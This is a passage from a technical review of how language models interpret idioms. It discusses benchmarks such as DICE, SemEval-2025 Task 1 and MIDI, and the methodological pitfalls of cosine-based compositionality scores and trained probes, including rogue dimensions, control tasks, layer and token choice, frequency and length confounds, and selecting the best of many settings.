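Most tests of behaviour measure whether a model can tell if a sentence uses an idiom figuratively or literally. In older datasets, the literal examples often change the idiom's form, as in "he kicked the tin bucket", so a model can get the answer without using the context. *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2024) introduced DICE, a dataset that keeps the form the same in both uses. It has 402 idioms in 2,066 sentences, half figurative and half literal. The figurative sentences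 came from existing collections. GPT-4 wrote the literal ones, and annotators trained in linguistics kept those that fully ruled out the figurative meaning.

The figurative and literal sentences in DICE still differ in other ways. The figurative ones average 28.1 words and the literal ones 15.4, and only the literal ones come from GPT-4. The models in this study mostly answered without seeing examples, so they had little chance to learn these differences, but a probe trained on DICE could easily use them to tell the two kinds of sentence apart.

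Mi and colleagues measured accuracy on single sentences and also used a stricter score, which counts an idiom as correct only if the model labels all its sentences correctly, in both senses. Llama 3.1 405B was the best model without examples, but its accuracy of 88% fell to 60% on the stricter score. They take drops like this as evidence that models rely on shallow cues instead of understanding the context.

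A drop is unavoidable, though, because each idiom has about five sentences. If a model is right on each sentence with probability a and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability roughly a⁵. The table shows this estimate using the actual average of 5.14 sentences.

| Model, without examples | Accuracy | Expected strict score | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.5% | 53% | 60.4% |
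| Llama 3 70B | 87.0% | 49% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 42% | 48.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5% | 24% | 32.8% |

All four models were more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. With independent errors, even someone who was right 95% of the time would be expected to get a strict score of only about 77%. The strict scores show that the models made errors on many idioms, but add little evidence of shallow processing beyond what their accuracy already provides.

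DICE gives clearer evidence about default readings. Llama 2 70B labelled all the figurative sentences correctly for 93% of idioms, but all the literal sentences for only 25%. The figures were 69% and 71% respectively for GPT-4o, and 79% and 80% for Llama 3.1 405B. The strongest models largely lacked the preference for figurative readings. These figures are safer to use than the study's separate accuracies for each sense, which appear to be F1 scores. For example, the smallest model labelled every literal sentence correctly, but its published literal accuracy is 66.7%, which is the F1 score of a model that always answers "literal".

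Reasoning at length before answering doesn't seem to help models much with idioms. *Stands to Reason* (2025) tested smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way. Across four datasets, including DICE, the benefit over comparable models without this training was relatively small, though it varied with model size and dataset.

### Choosing a picture or a meaning

A model can label a use of "elbow grease" as figurative without representing that it means hard work. *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that tested whether systems could identify what an expression means. Systems read a sentence containing an expression such as "bad apple" and ranked five pictures. Two pictures showed the figurative meaning, one strongly and one mildly. Two showed the literal meaning, also one strongly and one mildly, and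 the fifth was unrelated. The main measure was how often a system ranked the right picture first.

Three systems scored 93% on the English test, but it had only 15 items. On a larger set of 100 expressions, the best system scored 83%. Twelve people who took the same test averaged 71%, the best scored 86%, and combining their rankings gave 83%. Their errors suggest that the choice between a strong and a mild illustration was partly a matter of taste. The small tests were also unreliable, as one team got all 13 Portuguese test items right but scored only 45% on the larger Portuguese set.

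The best systems relied on workarounds to reach these scores. Several teams found that language models treated idioms as figurative even when the sentence used them literally. The winning team had its model write literal examples of the expression first, which raised its accuracy at distinguishing literal and figurative uses from 91.4% to 98.6%. Image models tended to read idioms literally, so another team replaced "dirty money" with "illegal money" before searching for a picture. A good score for the whole system therefore doesn't show that any one model in it represents the idiom well.

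A second edition of the competition used 15 languages other than English. Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) report in *MWE-2026 Shared Task* that the best system put the right picture first 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That system combined GPT-5.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like most of the other systems, it did better on literal uses (67%) than on figurative ones (55%).

Almheiri and colleagues found the reverse with written answers. Each question in their dataset, MIDI, presents an idiom in a sentence or conversation with four possible meanings, two figurative and two literal. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right meaning for 96% of figurative uses but only 51% of literal ones, and GPT-5.2 did so for 91% and 53%. On a sample from nine languages, native speakers averaged 94% over both kinds of use. The better of the two commercial models in each language averaged 81%.

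Models probably do poorly on literal uses in large part because they default to the figurative meaning. When the researchers asked about idioms without any context, Gemini favored the figurative meaning over the literal one by 79 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 55. Mixtral, an older and weaker model, showed almost no preference and had the highest literal accuracy, 64%. The wording of the question may also encourage the figurative answer, since "what does the phrase mean?" sounds like a request for a dictionary definition. Some literal options also fitted the conversation better than the sentence, especially in Japanese. But people answered the same questions well, so these problems with the questions can't explain the whole gap.

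The commercial models, the strongest in these tests, could identify the figurative meaning of most common idioms, but they were much less reliable at recognising when someone meant the words literally. When asked for an idiom's figurative meaning without any context, Gemini chose correctly 95% of the time and GPT-5.2 89%. In the 12 languages with the least digital text, they scored 92.5% and 84%. Newer models have since replaced both and may well perform better.

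Picture tests and written questions give opposite results partly because pictures encourage a literal reading and definitions encourage a figurative one. A picture of a rotten apple directly matches the words "bad apple", while a written definition matches the phrase's dictionary entry. Neither result alone shows whether a model generally favours literal or figurative meanings.

### Measuring both on the same idioms

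Several studies have connected a model's hidden states with its behaviour on the same idioms. Dankers and colleagues did so for translation, Oh and colleagues for next-word predictions, and Almheiri and colleagues for multiple-choice answers. But none gave each idiom a compositionality score and checked whether the model made more mistakes on idioms that scored as too literal.

CompComb comes closer, because it compares cosines and prompted answers for the same compounds. But the published results are averages, and we would need results for individual compounds to see whether a misleading vector goes with a wrong answer. For example, if the cosines and the answers were each right for 70% of the compounds, they could both be right for anywhere from 40% to 70% of them.

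Scores and behaviour can be compared directly in text-embedding models, because a low cosine similarity between an idiom and its paraphrase is itself a failure of the search system that relies on it. *IdioLink* (2026) tested 24 embedding models on finding texts with the same meaning across idiomatic, literal and simplified wording, and reports systematic limitations. The comparison is less direct for a chatbot, which can take an idiom's meaning from any part of its hidden states, including parts that barely affect the cosine.

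No study seems to have tested whether a chatbot's compositionality scores predict its errors on idioms, though the experiment would be fairly simple with an open model. Researchers could score the 280 English compounds that already have human ratings and paraphrases, then ask the same model to choose each compound's meaning in context. If the scores matter, they should predict the errors better than frequency alone does. A strong model might make too few errors on familiar idioms for this to work, so it would help to include rarer ones and to record the probability the model gives to the right meaning, not just whether it chose it.

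## What else moves the scores

Miletić and Schulte im Walde used the same BERT model to score the same 280 compounds, varying only how they computed the score. Across the many methods they tried, the scores' correlation with human ratings ranged from −0.649 to 0.706. A score can therefore fail to predict what a model does with idioms because something other than meaning affects it.

### A few coordinates can decide a cosine

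Each coordinate adds one term to a cosine. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine of 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97% of it. In layer 11 of BERT, a single coordinate contributed 88%. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. In the older static vectors, word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

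Rogue dimensions can raise every cosine. They can also vary a lot from token to token, and this changes which pairs look similar. Removing the top coordinate from BERT's layer 11 changed the cosines so much that the new ones accounted for only 5% of the variation in the old ones.

Suppose a model's vectors have three coordinates. The first two record meaning and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the vocabulary. The third is rogue, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5. The average of two words' vectors is (1, 1, 10), a literal phrase made of those words is at (1, 1, 3), and an idiom made of them is at (1, −1, 10). On the two meaning coordinates, the literal phrase matches the average exactly and the idiom is at right angles to it.

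| Vectors used | Literal phrase | Idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| After subtracting the mean | −0.71 | 0.89 |
| After standardising | 0.61 | 0.24 |

Subtracting the mean makes things worse here, because the third coordinate still varies far more than the others. Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which puts the two phrases in the right order.

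Timkey and van Schijndel tested these corrections on four sets of human ratings of word similarity. Standardising improved the match with human ratings in almost every layer of the four transformers, though not in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean helped much less in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary most. Replacing each coordinate with its rank within the vector also helped, and it doesn't require a corpus for calculating means.

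But rogue dimensions don't explain every poor result. When He and colleagues standardised their vectors, the ranking of compounds by similarity to their paraphrases barely changed.

It is also unclear whether these coordinates are just a nuisance. Setting the dominant ones to zero hardly changed the words that GPT-2 and XLNet predicted, although the mismatch between the coordinates' weight in the scores and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. But Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found extreme coordinates in the last layers of many newer models and traced them to a tendency to predict frequent words. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that after further training on a task, one such coordinate could be enough to do the task with few errors. Standardising the coordinates is safer than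 deleting them, since it keeps their information and only reduces their weight.

Rogue dimensions also respond to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine between tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. When GPT-2 is given a phrase without a sentence, the phrase's first word is in that position. In RoBERTa, the start token is there, which may be why Liu and Neubig could use a copy of the left part's start-token vector to approximate the phrase's start-token vector and still get a cosine of 0.9985.

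### What a probe can learn by itself

Another weakness of scores that rely on a trained probe is that a flexible probe can memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. Their probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "train" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the labels follow no pattern, the probe has to memorise the one for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

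| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large network could have reached its accuracy mostly by recognising words. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

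For idioms, the equivalent would be to give each expression a random label, "figurative" or "literal", regardless of how a given sentence uses it. A probe that did well on this would be recognising the expressions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. To check whether probes rely on a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning, it shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Shuffling the labels among sentences that contain the same idiom would show whether a probe can separate the idiom's uses. Testing the probe on idioms left out of its training data is simpler and nearly as good.

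Accuracy on a control task depends on the vectors as well as the probe, because the vectors encode which word they stand for. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on a control task that used random parts of speech. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the other evidence suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing probes on the same vectors.

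When a probe predicts numbers instead of labels, the control is to shuffle the targets. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) does this ten times and reports

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task)

Liu and Neubig also call their comparison with random phrases a control task. It corrects for anisotropy but not for memorising, because they didn't retrain the probe for it. This hardly matters for the affine probe, which has far too few adjustable numbers to memorise 823,000 phrases.

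It matters much more for the ridge regression that Nagar and colleagues used, which they may have tested on the compounds it was trained on. If so, an ordinary regression on OpenAI's vectors would explain about 70% of the variation even if the targets were shuffled. Ridge regression's penalty on large weights would lower this figure, but measuring by how much would require a control with shuffled targets.

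### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the vectors, and count the bits needed. If the probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending it takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.01 for p = 0.99. In the online version, the sender and receiver train a probe on the labels sent so far, use it to send the next batch, then retrain. The total is small if the probe learns the pattern from few examples. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this version and another that also counts the probe's complexity.

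Description length and accuracy can give very different results. On ELMo's starting vectors, a large probe was more accurate on random parts of speech (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173, so the real pattern was visible in description length and not in accuracy.

Liu and Neubig cite the description-length method, but they calculated the area under a curve of cosine similarity against the amount of training data. This area is larger when a probe learns quickly, but it isn't a description length, because a cosine isn't a probability. Anisotropy also narrows the range of scores, so for RoBERTa's start token, the areas for all six probes lie between 99.84 and 99.94.

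### An untrained model as a baseline

A control task checks the probe, but researchers can also check the model by replacing its trained weights with random ones. Voita and Titov did this to ELMo, keeping only its trained starting vectors.

| Vectors | Part-of-speech accuracy | Description length (online) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 91.3% | 462 kilobits |
| First layer, random weights | 95.7% | 294 kilobits |
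| First layer, trained | 97.8% | 192 kilobits |

Randomly mixing in the neighbouring words gave about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. Much of a probe's success on the trained layer therefore comes from the words in the sentence and the design of the network.

This baseline would be useful for compositionality scores because layers with random weights can't have learned that a gravy train is a source of easy money. If their scores still correlated with human ratings, the cause would have to be the starting vectors, the length of the phrase or the sentences around it. The obvious setting to test compares each word with its context in layer 1, which gave BERT its correlation of 0.706. A random layer might also do fairly well there if the starting vectors already show that "gravy" is out of place among words about contracts.

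### Which layer and which token

Researchers often take vectors from the last layer, but according to the 2024 survey by Miletić and Schulte im Walde, most studies that compared layers got better results from lower ones. Brglez got the best results on Slovene metaphors from the starting vectors. Burdick and colleagues got theirs from layer 1, using more than 25,000 paraphrase pairs. When Tan and Jiang tested whether BERT could detect idioms, performance levelled off around layer 4. One exception is Buijtelaar and Pezzelle, who got their best results on one-word compounds from late layers.

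Later layers blend words together, which may explain the results for idioms, as it may in the BERT search, but not the result for paraphrases. Rogue dimensions may be part of the explanation, since they barely affect cosines in the starting vectors but dominate them in later layers. After Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the vectors, later layers matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as middle ones, or better. Some of the early layers' advantage may therefore come from a flaw in cosine as a measure. Repeating the BERT search with standardised vectors would test this.

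The best layer can also depend on the phrase. Tan and Jiang found that performance on pairs of literal paraphrases was highest at layer 0 and then fell, while performance on idioms stayed fairly stable across layers. A study that uses only one layer may therefore favour one kind of phrase. The layer where a meaning forms may not be the layer where cosine similarity captures it best, so the interventions that place idiom meaning in early layers don't establish which layer to use.

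The choice of token matters as much. The survey reports that averaging the vectors of the phrase's own words usually works better than using the start token, which does badly on compounds. Processing the words together also helps. Garcia and colleagues got a correlation of 0.37 by comparing compounds in and out of context, but it fell to 0.16 when BERT read each word of the out-of-context compound separately.

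In left-to-right models, averaging dilutes the figurative meaning more in longer idioms. Suppose the last word's hidden state represents that meaning perfectly, and the earlier words' states are at right angles to it and to each other. If all the states have the same length, the average over n words has a cosine with the figurative meaning of

1 / √n

Averaging over the idiom's words gives 0.71 for "gravy train", 0.58 for "kick the bucket" and 0.50 for "a piece of cake", so the longer idioms look more literal even though the model represents all three equally well. Using only the last word avoids this dilution, but in Llama the figurative reading overtook the literal one only at the word after the idiom. Researchers could report results for the average, the last word and the next word to show whether their conclusion depends on the choice.

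A word's position can also affect the scores. Burdick and colleagues found that the same word in two different positions had less similar vectors than two different words in the same position. Replacing "grey matter" with "brain" moves every later word one place earlier, so a comparison of whole sentences partly measures the effect of that shift. An unrelated replacement of the same length as "brain" would show how large that effect is.

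### Frequency, length and word pieces

Frequency can affect a score through the rogue dimensions. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links these dimensions to how often tokens occur, so cosines may partly sort phrases into common and rare ones. The survey found that studies of noun compounds disagree on whether low frequency hurts results, helps them or makes no difference. Some of the disagreement may come from properties related to frequency, such as how many other compounds a word appears in.

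Liu and Neubig matched the phrases in CHIP on frequency, which stops frequency from creating a false agreement between scores and ratings. But frequency still adds noise to the scores. With DeBERTa's averaged vectors, more common phrases tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.22).

For the older sets of compounds, where people's ratings rise with frequency, a partial correlation is an easy correction. If s is the score, h the human rating and f the frequency, it is

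(r_sh − r_sf × r_hf) / √((1 − r_sf²)(1 − r_hf²))

In the data of Reddy and colleagues, the ratings of 90 compounds correlate with frequency at 0.58. Suppose a score correlates with those ratings at 0.60 and with frequency at 0.50. The partial correlation between the score and the ratings, controlling for frequency, is 0.44. This may overcorrect if frequent compounds really are more compositional, so it is best to report both the 0.60 and the 0.44.

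Length matters most for averaged vectors. If every token's vector has the same length and is at right angles to the others, a probe that copied everything after the first token would give a phrase of n tokens a score of

√((n − 1) / n)

The result is 0.71 for two tokens, 0.87 for four and 0.95 for ten, whatever the phrase means. Comparing phrases of equal length removes the effect of length, which is one advantage of using two-word compounds.

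Words that the tokenizer splits into several pieces can get too much weight. BERT splits "gravy" into three pieces, so a plain average over the tokens of "gravy train" is three-quarters "gravy". Averaging each word's pieces first, and then the words, gives both words equal weight.

Tokenizers can also split words in the wrong place. *To Split or Not to Split* (Jenkins, Miletić and Schulte im Walde, 2023) gives the example of the German "Geschmackssache" (matter of taste), which a standard tokenizer cuts into "Geschmack", "ss" and "ache", although the second word is "Sache". Splitting compounds correctly beforehand helped in some of the paper's tests. The effect of bad splits may often be modest, since Pinter and colleagues found that vectors from BERT's own splits of English compounds had cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9 with vectors from correct splits. But the match was closer for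 more transparent compounds, so bad splits could affect idioms more than literal phrases.

### Choosing the best of many settings

With so many choices of layer, token and formula, researchers often try many combinations and report the best. Some will do well by luck. If a score had nothing to do with the ratings, its correlation over n compounds would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about

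1 / √(n − 1)

which is 0.11 for 90 compounds and 0.06 for 280. The table gives the highest correlation to expect from luck alone if the settings were independent.

| Settings tried | 90 compounds | 280 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 13 (each layer of BERT, counting the starting vectors) | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 91 (every span of adjacent layers) | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 41,496 (the full BERT search) | 0.44 | 0.25 |

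Reporting the best of many settings can inflate a real correlation, though luck alone can't explain BERT's 0.706. If 91 settings all had a true correlation of 0.60, each correlation measured on 280 compounds would typically be off by about 0.04, and the highest would be about 0.69. The inflation is smaller in practice because real settings overlap. Researchers can avoid it by using some of the compounds to choose the setting and the rest to measure the correlation.

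Correcting the significance levels doesn't solve this problem. Liu and Neubig used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest of eight p-values by eight, the next by seven, and so on. The correction makes a lucky result less likely to count as significant, but it doesn't lower the correlation.

### Controls in the main studies

The main studies controlled for different things, so two results can disagree because of the controls as easily as because of the models.

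| Study | Controls | What could still move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Cordeiro and colleagues | Tested the chosen model on 100 new compounds; measured the effect of frequency | Frequency |
| Miletić and Schulte im Walde (BERT search) | Varied layers, pooling and number of sentences; drew new samples of sentences | Choosing the best setting; the topics of the sentences |
| Buijtelaar and Pezzelle | Compared BERT with GloVe; removed the context; reversed the compounds | Word pieces; choosing the best layer |
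| Liu and Neubig | Random phrases; phrases matched for frequency and grammar; Holm correction | Length; use of the last layer only |
| Nagar and colleagues | Random pairs; invented compounds | Memorising by the ridge regression; BERT's start token |
| He and colleagues | Random pairs matched for frequency; neutral sentences; paraphrases without shared words; standardised vectors | Averaging in Llama 2; length of the paraphrases |
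| Wold and colleagues | Compared idiomatic with literal compounds | Frequency |
| Mi and colleagues (masking) | Several models and similarity measures | The loss of any word; idiom length; choosing the best setting |
| Oh and colleagues | Literal and figurative paraphrases; random attention heads | Random heads mostly from later layers |
| *Anatomy of an Idiom* | Replacement words close in meaning and grammar to the originals | A general shift towards adjectives |
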